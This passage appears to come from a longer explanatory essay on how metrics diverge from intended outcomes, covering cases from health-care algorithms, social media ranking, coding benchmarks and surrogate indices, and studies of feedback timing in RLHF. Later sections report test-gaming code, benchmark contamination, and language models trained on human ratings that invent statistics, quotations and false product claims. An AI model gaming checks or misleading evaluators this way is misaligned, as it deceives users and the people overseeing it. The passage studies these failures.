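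Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Human review of a score is therefore a weak safeguard when the score also determines which patients the reviewers look at.

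The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared in October 2019, they were working together on a better predictor and hoped to include it in a future version of the product. The 84% figure comes from an experiment on the manufacturer's data, so it doesn't show how patients fared after a change in practice.

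Even the better labels are proxies. The programme is meant to help patients, but the algorithms identify those who are ill, on the assumption that the sickest benefit most. Testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

### What people click and what they say they want

The health-care algorithm had a fairly clear intended outcome, but with social media, people disagree about what the outcome is and whose report of it should count. Platforms often rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares or viewing time. This treats behaviour as evidence of what users want, though platforms can also ask them directly.

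Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared these two kinds of evidence on Twitter, now X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users who installed a browser extension. For each user, the extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm had selected, while hiding them from the user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user all these tweets in random order and asked about each one, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

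Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations of the recent tweets' ratings. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose were much angrier, and its selection as a whole contained more hostility towards the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform.

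A company that looked only at the overall rating would conclude that engagement roughly tracked what users wanted. But as with the health-care algorithm, the average hid a group of cases where the metric did worse. This is a good reason to break results down by the categories where the written explanation of the metric seems most likely to fail.

Milli and colleagues also recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected users to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious when reading the algorithm's choices, reasoning that platforms keep whichever algorithm brings people back. Users did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Because the researchers had recorded their prediction, they could not later claim to have expected the increase in negative emotions.

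The researchers simulated an alternative, ranking posts by what users say they want. From each user's roughly twenty tweets, they chose the ten the user rated highest. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement algorithm's choices, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

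Stated preferences may therefore be a better measure of what a user wants and still not be a good measure of what is healthy for public debate. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, such hostility fell greatly, and exposure to the user's own side didn't increase. That rule adds a social goal that users didn't necessarily choose, so someone has to decide whether the platform should pursue it.

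The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per user, around half of them already selected for engagement. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users generally. The study captured a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

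### Testing a metric on cases

Once a developer has named the outcome, they should collect cases and measure both the metric and the outcome on each. The cases should resemble the work people will use the metric for, and come from both high-scoring and ordinary systems. They should also include some that the metric marks as failures. If the support company called only customers with closed tickets, it would never learn about faults it had fixed on tickets that stayed open.

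Whoever judges the outcome should not know the metric's result or which system produced the work, since knowing either could influence the judgement. Judgements will still contain errors, which the developer can estimate by including cases whose correct answer is already known or by having several people judge the same case.

In March 2026, METR published a test of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. An AI agent receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, then writes a change to the code. An automated grader checks the change with tests that the agent cannot see. The metric is the grader's pass rate. METR used the software maintainers' willingness to accept the change as the outcome.

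METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), who reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that a maintainer can *merge*, or accept into the project. The AI-written pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's problems. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and did not tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written.

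The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which had previously been merged. Reviewers' decisions evidently depend partly on taste and circumstances. METR therefore divided each acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average across the models, the maintainers' rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated grader's before this correction and 24.2 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise.

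The correction has its own uncertainty. Reading a corrected score of 50% as "half of the changes were good enough" assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. More generally,

> share of good changes = (a − f) / (s − f),

where a is the acceptance rate for the agent, s is the rate at which maintainers accept good changes, and f is the rate at which they accept bad ones. With a = 34%, s = 68% and f = 0, the share is 50%. If maintainers also accept one bad change in ten, it falls to 41%.

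METR's confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the 68% itself. With only 47 human-written changes, sampling error is about 13 points in either direction. Dividing 34% by the two ends of that range gives corrected scores of roughly 42% and 62%. A larger set of known good cases would have been an easy improvement, but this uncertainty is too small to explain the gap.

The maintainers reviewed mainly changes that had passed the automated tests, and METR counted the rest as failures. To check this assumption, METR had maintainers look at 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems. They found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. METR did not choose these changes at random, so the result supports the assumption only weakly.

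Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons matter because a user who needs a quick repair may tolerate clumsy code, but not a repair that doesn't work. METR also counted how many changes the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, and found a similar gap.

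The grader and the maintainers also differed on how the models compared. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, once using the grader's verdicts and once using the maintainers'.

| Model | Time horizon by automated grader | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
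| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when the grader judges the work but is level with the weakest model when the maintainers do. METR found its code quality substantially worse than the Claude models'. The individual figures are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, and METR is confident only that the grader's verdicts give much longer horizons than the maintainers' verdicts do. Someone choosing between models should still check whether the two sets of verdicts rank them in the same order, as well as the average gap between the two.

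METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automated checks during their reviews, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for the agents to meet.

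The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is for current agents. Most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, which suggests that the gap could shrink. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, because the maintainers' rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's. But that difference was much smaller and not statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

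### When the test is at fault

Automated tests can reject good code, as well as pass bad code as the maintainers' verdicts show. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

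The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, checked for a function name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working solution that used a different name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

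These percentages apply only to problems that were difficult for o3, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. Across the whole benchmark, the audit implies that at least 82 of 500 problems (about 16%) are flawed. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

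The audit is compatible with METR's finding that the grader had wrongly rejected a change for only one problem in 27. OpenAI's engineers were judging the tests, while METR's maintainers were judging particular changes, and a change that fails a faulty test can still be bad code.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the problems during training. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code of one human-written fix. Every leading model OpenAI tested could recall the fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. This raises a model's score by letting it meet requirements that the description leaves out. In one case, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it had apparently recalled from the software's release notes.

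Excessively strict tests therefore lower the benchmark's scores, while prior exposure to the answers raises them. These errors won't cancel out exactly, because a model with more exposure gains more. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited the replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the replacement's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. This time the reviewers also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. Engineers found this problem in 9.4% of tasks, but an AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1%. The difference matters to anyone who plans to have models check their benchmarks, because tests that check too little are the easiest for a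 system to exploit.

### Testing the people along with the system

A benchmark can also accurately measure a system working alone and still mislead, because the outcome depends on the people who use the system. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

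The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group, which used whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. Participants chose a response and named the conditions they had considered, giving 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

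On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best response in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often as people using the models, and had significantly higher odds (1.76 times) of naming a relevant condition.

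The control group let the researchers test whether the chatbot helped, which is usually closer to what people want to know. Without it, they could have reported only that people with chatbots did worse than chatbots alone. The support company needs a control group too, because some faults would disappear within 30 days even if the assistant did nothing.

The transcripts help to locate the failure. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases:

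| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one while talking to a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the drop came from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant details, and only seven of these users added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

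A further drop came between the conversation and the user's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. The conditions users chose from these were right only slightly more often, at 38.7%, so relevant suggestions were of limited use to users who couldn't tell them from the wrong ones.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results correlated only weakly.

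The models in the trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also imagining an illness, so the trial measured their decisions and not their health. But we can't tell from newer models' exam scores whether people use them more successfully, since high exam scores did not predict successful use in the trial. A Nature Asia (2026) press release about the trial reports the researchers' conclusion that current language models are not ready for use in direct patient care.

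### Wrong metric, narrow metric or gaming

The health-care algorithm predicted cost, which was the wrong metric for its purpose because it understated the needs of Black patients. More accurate predictions of cost would not have solved this problem. The fix was to change what the algorithm predicted.

A high MedQA score is evidence that a model can answer exam questions, but it doesn't show that patients will make better decisions with the model's help. Similarly, the coding tests, when they work properly, check whether code behaves in certain ways but not whether a maintainer would want it. These metrics can still be useful for what they measure, as long as the developer measures the rest of the outcome separately.

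Either kind of metric can be gamed, but a gap between metric and outcome doesn't show that gaming has occurred. An agent that fixes a fault with clumsy code has done part of the job, whereas one that writes code to recognise the test and return the expected answer has exploited the grader. Both sorts of change might pass the tests and fail the maintainers' review, so someone would have to read the rejected changes to learn how many of each contributed to METR's 24-point gap.

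Twitter's ranking is closer to gaming, since the algorithm searches for posts that raise engagement and seems to have found political tweets that users would rather not see. But Milli and colleagues compared engagement with users' wishes at only one point in time, so they could not show whether engagement had tracked those wishes better before Twitter began to optimise for it.

A developer can look for that kind of change by repeating the blind comparison on versions with more and less training on the metric, using similar cases for each. If version B of the support assistant received harder tickets than version A, that could explain why a smaller share of its closed tickets stayed fixed. If the tickets were comparable, the company would have reason to suspect the training, and could read version B's replies to see how it was closing tickets without fixing faults. The company should repeat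 the comparison after release, when the assistant will handle customers and problems that the test cases did not include.

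## Using early signals for outcomes that arrive late

The support company can call customers 30 days after a ticket closes, but it also wants them to renew their subscriptions, and it may take a year to find out whether they do. By then it will have replaced the version of the assistant they used. Online platforms have the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities said about the problem at a workshop. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The results that matter most to the platforms usually take longer to appear.

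Developers therefore rely on surrogates to predict the late effects of a change. A measurement can correlate with the outcome and still be a poor surrogate. For example, customers whose tickets stay quiet for a week may renew more often because satisfied customers neither complain nor leave. To judge a new version by its quiet tickets, the company has to assume that whatever this version does to keep tickets quiet also leads customers to renew.

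### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can develop into a lethal rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with a drug would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, a medical review, describes the trial's 1,498 patients, who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had weakly pumping hearts, and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators randomly assigned them to encainide, flecainide or a placebo.

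The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but in 1989 an interim analysis showed that more patients were dying on the drugs than on the placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs and then tested a third, ethmozine, but abandoned it in 1992 for the same reason. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common with the drugs as without them, but were more often fatal in patients taking the drugs. The drugs therefore affected survival in a way that counting extra beats could not detect.

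A small trial of another drug, lorcainide, showed a similar pattern. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines its results:

| | Lorcainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 48 | 47 |
| Deaths by week 6 | 9 (19%) | 1 (2%) |
| Severe arrhythmias at week 6, among patients with a recording | 2 of 24 (8%) | 13 of 34 (38%) |

The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug, and noted that they had not designed the trial to evaluate survival. But only patients who were alive and still in the trial could be recorded at week 6. If the drug killed the patients with the worst arrhythmias, the survivors' recordings would look better as a result. The support company would make a similar mistake if it counted quiet tickets only among remaining customers.

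### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can stand in for an outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. His main condition is that once we know the surrogate, knowing who received the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. For an outcome such as death, this means

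> λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the death rate at time t among people still alive, S is the surrogate's history up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The surrogate must also help to predict the outcome, so λ(t | S) must differ from λ(t). A correlation between surrogate and outcome supports only this second condition. CAST's drugs broke the first, because they reduced extra beats and raised mortality at the same time. A patient with few extra beats was in more danger if a drug was the reason.

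The first condition can fail in two ways. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in CAST, or something unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, which is called *confounding*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that confounding can make a surrogate misleading even when the treatment's whole effect passes through it. For example, people with plenty of free time use a platform more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. Anyone who compares users will attribute some of the effect of free time to this week's activity, and so overestimate the benefit of raising activity.

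Statistical adjustment may not remove this error. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which researchers compared the experimental results with estimates from ordinary user data. Despite extensive controls, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The condition also applies to a particular treatment, so a surrogate can meet it for one drug and fail it for another. The claim that quiet tickets are a valid surrogate for renewals is therefore incomplete unless the company specifies which changes to the assistant it covers.

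### Combining several early measures

A treatment is less likely to bypass five early measures than one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use this idea to estimate a late effect from two sets of data. One contains past cases, with their early measures and late outcomes. The other is a new experiment, in which only the early measures are available so far. The method has four steps:

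1. In the past data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and people's background characteristics.
2. Run the new experiment and record the same early measures in both arms.
3. Use the model to predict the late outcome of everyone in the experiment. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
4. Subtract the average prediction in the control arm from the average in the treatment arm.

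Suppose a school authority wants to know whether smaller classes will raise high school graduation rates, but so far has only test scores. In past data (invented for this example), the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.2 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 3 points and reading scores by 5, the estimated effect on graduation is 0.4 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2 percentage points.

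The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The first is that nothing relevant differs between the arms of the experiment apart from the treatment, once we allow for background characteristics, and random assignment takes care of this. The second is Prentice's condition, which Athey and colleagues call *surrogacy* and write as

> W ⊥ Y | S, X.

Here W is the treatment, Y the late outcome, S the early measures and X the background characteristics. The symbol ⊥ means that W and Y are independent among people with the same S and X. The third assumption, *comparability*, is that the early measures predict the outcome the same way in the past data and the new experiment.

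Researchers can't use the two datasets to test whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because one lacks the treatment and the other lacks the outcome. They have to argue for these assumptions from what they know about the case, and using several measures can strengthen the argument. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks as a surrogate for purchases. Clicks predicted purchases when the advertisements were informative, but a clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second measure would reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

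### Nine years of job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. In a randomised trial in Riverside, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 did not. Records covered the next nine years (36 quarters), so the researchers already knew the long-term effect, which was an increase of 6.4 percentage points in the average quarterly employment rate.

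They then set aside Riverside's later results and tried to predict them. For past data they used 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the programme there. The table compares the index with a simpler method, which estimates the nine-year effect as the average effect so far.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
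|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The simpler method did badly because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true figure, seven and a half years before that figure was available. It was about as accurate for earnings, estimating an effect of $239 a quarter when the true effect was $249.

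This is an impressive result, but the researchers could confirm that six quarters were enough only because they had data for all 36. Someone who had stopped after three would have underestimated the effect by a third. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so the index was built from part of the outcome it was used to predict.

Athey and colleagues could also use the full data to test the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable by the sixth quarter, when being in the programme predicted only 0.4 points of extra employment among people with the same early record, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The comparability assumption failed. Employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than the pooled data would predict from six quarters of early measures, and 1.5 points lower with twelve quarters. Both gaps were statistically significant. The index was still accurate,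 but that doesn't show that a similar violation would be harmless elsewhere.

The researchers also used the six quarters of data to calculate the range of possible effects without each assumption. The range was −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy and −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability. Both ranges include zero, so it is unclear whether the programme helped unless both assumptions are made, and the precise estimate of 6.1 depends heavily on them. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that an evaluation of a new job-training programme, for instance, could use one of them.

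### When the surrogate has the wrong sign

In a *surrogate paradox*, a change improves the surrogate but harms the outcome, even though the two normally rise together. Suppose that in the support company's past data, a 10-point rise in the share of tickets that stay quiet for seven days preceded a 2-point rise in yearly renewals. An index fitted to this data predicts a 0.2-point rise in renewals for each 1-point rise in quiet tickets. A new version of the assistant then raises the share of quiet tickets by 10 points by making human help harder to reach. Some customers who can't reach a person when they need one don't renew, which lowers yearly renewals by 3 points.

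| | Effect on renewals |
|---|---|
| More quiet tickets (10 × 0.2) | +2 points |
| Human help harder to reach | −3 points |
| **Predicted by the index** | **+2 points** |
| **Actual result** | **−1 point** |

The company could have made this mistake even with a perfectly run experiment. The 10-point gain is real, and the weight of 0.2 accurately describes the past. Surrogacy fails because the new version affects renewals in a way that doesn't involve quiet tickets. The example also favors the index by assuming that the extra quiet tickets are worth as much as the old ones. If they all came from customers who had given up, they might be worth nothing, and the result would be −3.

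The company could add another early measure, such as the share of customers who ask for a person and reach one within an hour. But if access to staff hardly varied in the past data, the model can't reliably weight the new measure.

Most of the workshop participants thought such reversals were uncommon. Microsoft researchers had reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment where a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But Sigerson and colleagues also list kinds of change that make reversals more likely, including changes to content quality, aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games, and some pricing experiments. When Facebook switched off, for a random group of users, parts of its ranking formula that penalised clickbait and similar material, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. Bing deliberately gave some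 people worse search results. They put more effort into refining their searches to complete the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

The true frequency of reversals is hard to establish. The published literature probably overstates how common they are, because reversals make interesting papers. Platforms also usually stop an experiment early when the result is clearly good or bad, so the experiments that run for a year aren't typical.

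### Choosing proxies from past experiments

A platform with many completed experiments can check directly whether an early measure would have led to the right decisions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The tests, which randomly assigned users to different versions of a product, compared 1,098 new versions with existing ones. The outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days, and the surrogate index used only the first 14 days of that measure.

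Zhang and colleagues put the agreement between the index and the full 63-day results at about 95%. That looks slightly too high, because they also report that the index showed no significant effect in 86.5% of cases and the full results in 79%, which allows agreement of 92.5% at most. Always answering "no effect" would agree with the full results 79% of the time. The versions Netflix would have launched give a more useful comparison. For every 100 that the full results supported, the index would have picked 65, plus about 17 that the full results did not support. None of the versions it picked turned out to be significantly harmful.

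Two-week tests miss 35 of every 100 good versions, but they leave time for more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up the loss, while the shorter cycle could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that extra experiments take few resources and that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones. The long-term outcome also covers only 63 days, including the first 14.

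The workshop participants agreed that the early version of the outcome itself is often hard to beat as a surrogate. They mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, which helps explain why their view seems to conflict with the GAIN results. After six quarters of GAIN, the average effect so far was nearly double the true effect, but even the poor estimates correctly showed that the programme raised employment. A company that needs to know the size of an effect, perhaps to compare it with the cost, has more reason to build an index.

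The early version of an outcome can also be too noisy to show anything. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This works out as

> quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal),

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies from one experiment to another, and the noise is the random error in measuring it. Both are variances. More users mean less noise, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. In this invented example, metric A tracks the outcome more closely but is much noisier:

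| | r | Quality in a small experiment | Quality with ten times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A (noise/signal of 8 in the small experiment) | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Metric B (noise/signal of 1 in the small experiment) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 tests of a large recommendation system, combining three metrics with weights that depended on the size of the test. On tests they had not used for fitting, the combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric. The improvement is modest, and a correlation of 0.3 still leaves most of the variation in long-term effects unexplained.

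Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, found the same trade-off at Google, using 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments. Sensitive metrics, those that often showed a significant effect, tended to be less closely related to the long-term outcome. The researchers' method looks for *Pareto optimal* combinations of metrics, meaning that no other combination does better on sensitivity or on closeness to the outcome without doing worse on the other. Some of these proxies were eight times as sensitive as the outcome metric and consistently moved in the same direction as it.

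Past experiments can make a proxy look better than it is. If the treatment group by chance has more enthusiastic users, the proxy and the long-term outcome will both be higher, even if the treatment does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that simulated experiments with no real treatment show strong relations between metrics for this reason. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then compare the treatment's effect on the proxy in one half with its effect on the outcome in the other, so that the same chance differences between users don't affect both estimates.

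Netflix has also used past tests to choose its decision rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how the company compared candidate rules on 123 tests and, as a result, adopted a new proxy, which it had since computed for 257 tests. The 123 tests were chosen for their similarity to those where the proxy would be used. Tripuraneni and colleagues likewise assume that effects in new and past experiments come from the same distribution, and warn that their method may do poorly when conditions change a lot.

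### Training a system on the index

A system trained directly on an index is unlikely to satisfy that assumption. The past experiments tested changes that people designed, usually because they thought users would benefit, and a colleague could object to a change that hid the helpline. The relation between quiet tickets and renewals comes from changes that passed this human filter. Reinforcement learning with predicted renewals as the reward would strengthen any behaviour that raised the prediction, including behaviour no designer would have proposed.

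People can break the relation this way too. One workshop participant described a team that finds, in past experiments, that engagement on day 7 correlates with engagement on day 60. The team then raises engagement on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days. The past experiments don't show how these notifications affect engagement on day 60. A learning algorithm could find the same trick by trial and error, without anyone noticing that the past experiments didn't cover it.

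Training can also try many thousands of replies, whereas Netflix's 200 tests compared an average of five or six new versions each. This larger search makes an extremal Goodhart failure more likely. The company could refit the index on data from the trained assistant, but it would have to wait a year for the renewals, and further training could then exploit the new index.

There is some evidence that optimising an index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a customer-targeting policy learned from an index of 18-month revenue. After the first month, estimates of the average effect based on the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Policies learned directly from the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues report that the index-based policy did about as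 well as one learned from the true outcome, though the comparison had little statistical power.

A targeting policy decides only who receives a treatment that people have already designed, so it has few ways to raise the index without raising revenue. A support assistant has many more because it writes its own replies. The company would be safer using the index to compare a few finished versions than as a reward. It would still need to run a few experiments for the full year, since Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate an index without some long-run experiments. If the company trains on the index, at least one of those experiments should include the trained version, because results from earlier versions can't show whether the index still predicts the long-term outcome after training. Developers who can't wait that long sometimes simulate the consequences instead.

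## Collecting feedback after the consequences are known

The support company could ask customers to rate a conversation as soon as it ends, or it could wait 30 days. A customer who rates it straight away has to guess whether the fault will return, and will probably rely on what the assistant has just told them. If two assistants both recommend a restart, the one that promises a permanent fix will tend to get the better rating, even if the fault returns for both customers the next day.

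A rating is *foresight feedback* if someone gives it before the consequences of an answer are known, and *hindsight feedback* if they give it after seeing real or simulated consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on foresight feedback sets up a Goodhart problem. The value of advice depends on what people do with it and what happens next, so an immediate rating is partly a prediction, which the advice itself can distort. Training then favours what they call positive illusion, which means inventing or exaggerating good features and leaving out bad ones. Users are harmed because they overrate the advice and then act on it.

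In one test conversation, a simulated customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both have 8K, and cost $1,860 and $1,438 respectively. Television B costs $1,010, but the product list doesn't give its resolution. An assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly said that A and C had 8K, but then recommended B as the cheapest television with 8K, and the customer bought it. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended C.

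### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

In an earlier experiment with human raters, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and then asked people to judge the results. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to test it.

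For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task | Rise in human approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
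|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that people found persuasive, and the trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the students' own tests but was still wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

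In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that, during training, the software cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check whether the argument was true.

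Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text to both models, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the missing-text problems but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking didn't return, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original result. They reran only the reading task with the general reward and didn't repeat the human study.

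Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

The original percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a well-run RLHF process misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say it has already occurred in products trained on users' own reactions. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o is one example of such training. Their corrected experiment also shows how much it helps raters to be able to check an answer. But someone rating advice about next month can't check the result today, however much text they have.

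### Foresight and hindsight in symbols

Liang and colleagues separate the state of the world, s, from the person's state of mind after the conversation, z. In the television example, s includes whether B has 8K, and z includes whether the customer thinks it does. The person then takes a series of actions, and the total utility of what follows is

> U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

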